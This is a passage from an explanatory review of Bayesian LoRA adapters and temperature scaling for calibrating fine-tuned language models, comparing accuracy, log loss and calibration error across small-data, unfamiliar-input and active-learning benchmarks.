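| TFB | 92.3 / 0.268 | 71.5 / 2.060 | 84.2 / 0.613 | 96.7 / 0.091 |
| BLoB | 92.3 / 0.217 | 73.9 / 0.722 | 84.7 / 0.416 | 96.2 / 0.102 |
| ScalaBL | 91.9 / 0.210 | 73.4 / 0.803 | 83.0 / 0.391 | 94.8 / 0.141 |

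On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling nearly matched the best Bayesian methods. On the curves, which had 10,000 training examples, ordinary LoRA was well calibrated and no method did better, while ScalaBL and the ensemble did worse. In the third setting, the ensemble was best on both measures.

A weight distribution should help most in the second setting, which has only 160 training examples. BLoB and ScalaBL did raise accuracy there by about two points, but their log loss was worse than the 0.693 that results from always predicting a probability of 0.5. Ordinary LoRA was worse than that baseline by a wide margin, and only temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation improved on it.

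Temperature scaling had an advantage in that comparison, because the validation set for Winogrande contained 30,164 labeled examples. Someone with only 160 would need to hold some of them back to fit the temperature. Temperature scaling might still work well, since fitting a single number takes few examples, but the comparison does not test that.

The differences shrink with more data. With the eight-billion-weight model trained on 10,234 Winogrande examples, ordinary LoRA had 85.9% accuracy and a log loss of 0.362, while BLoB had 85.0% and 0.356. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when the training set is small and the pretrained model knows little about the task. They consider temperature scaling the simpler choice for someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

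Lin and colleagues found a less consistent pattern with Llama-2-7B. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than their method on the hard science questions (4.6 points against 9.2), but a higher one on Winogrande with 640 training examples (12.8 against 4.9). Averaged over six datasets, ECE was 6.4 for temperature scaling, 5.0 for their method, 5.1 for BLoB and 4.8 for the Laplace approximation. Part of their method's gain may come from label smoothing, a training technique that discourages confident predictions.

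### Unfamiliar inputs and choosing what to label

A temperature fitted on familiar data can still reduce calibration error on unfamiliar data, even though it applies the same correction to every input. Lin and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health, where all methods answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly. Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE over the four subjects from 35.5 points for ordinary LoRA to 18.2, and their distribution over weights did only slightly better, at 15.2. Every method remained badly overconfident.

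Samplawski and colleagues got a similar result by adding increasing noise to radiology images. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA still assigned high confidence even to its wrong answers, while the Bayesian methods assigned much lower confidence. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The benchmark's clearest case for a weight distribution is active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label. Starting from ten random examples of the curve task, each round trains a new adapter, scores 1,000 unlabeled examples and requests labels for the ten that score highest. For methods with draws, the score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. This favors examples where a label could settle a disagreement between the predictions. In the first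 section's example, the two networks that give a label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 produce a score of 0.693 − 0.199 = 0.494, and the two that agree on 0.5 produce a score of zero. Ordinary LoRA and temperature scaling have no draws, so they rank examples by entropy alone.

All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation reached a lower log loss than the single adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, and the ensemble was also strong. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the Laplace approximation failed because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. Since each method chose its own examples and made its own predictions, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples.
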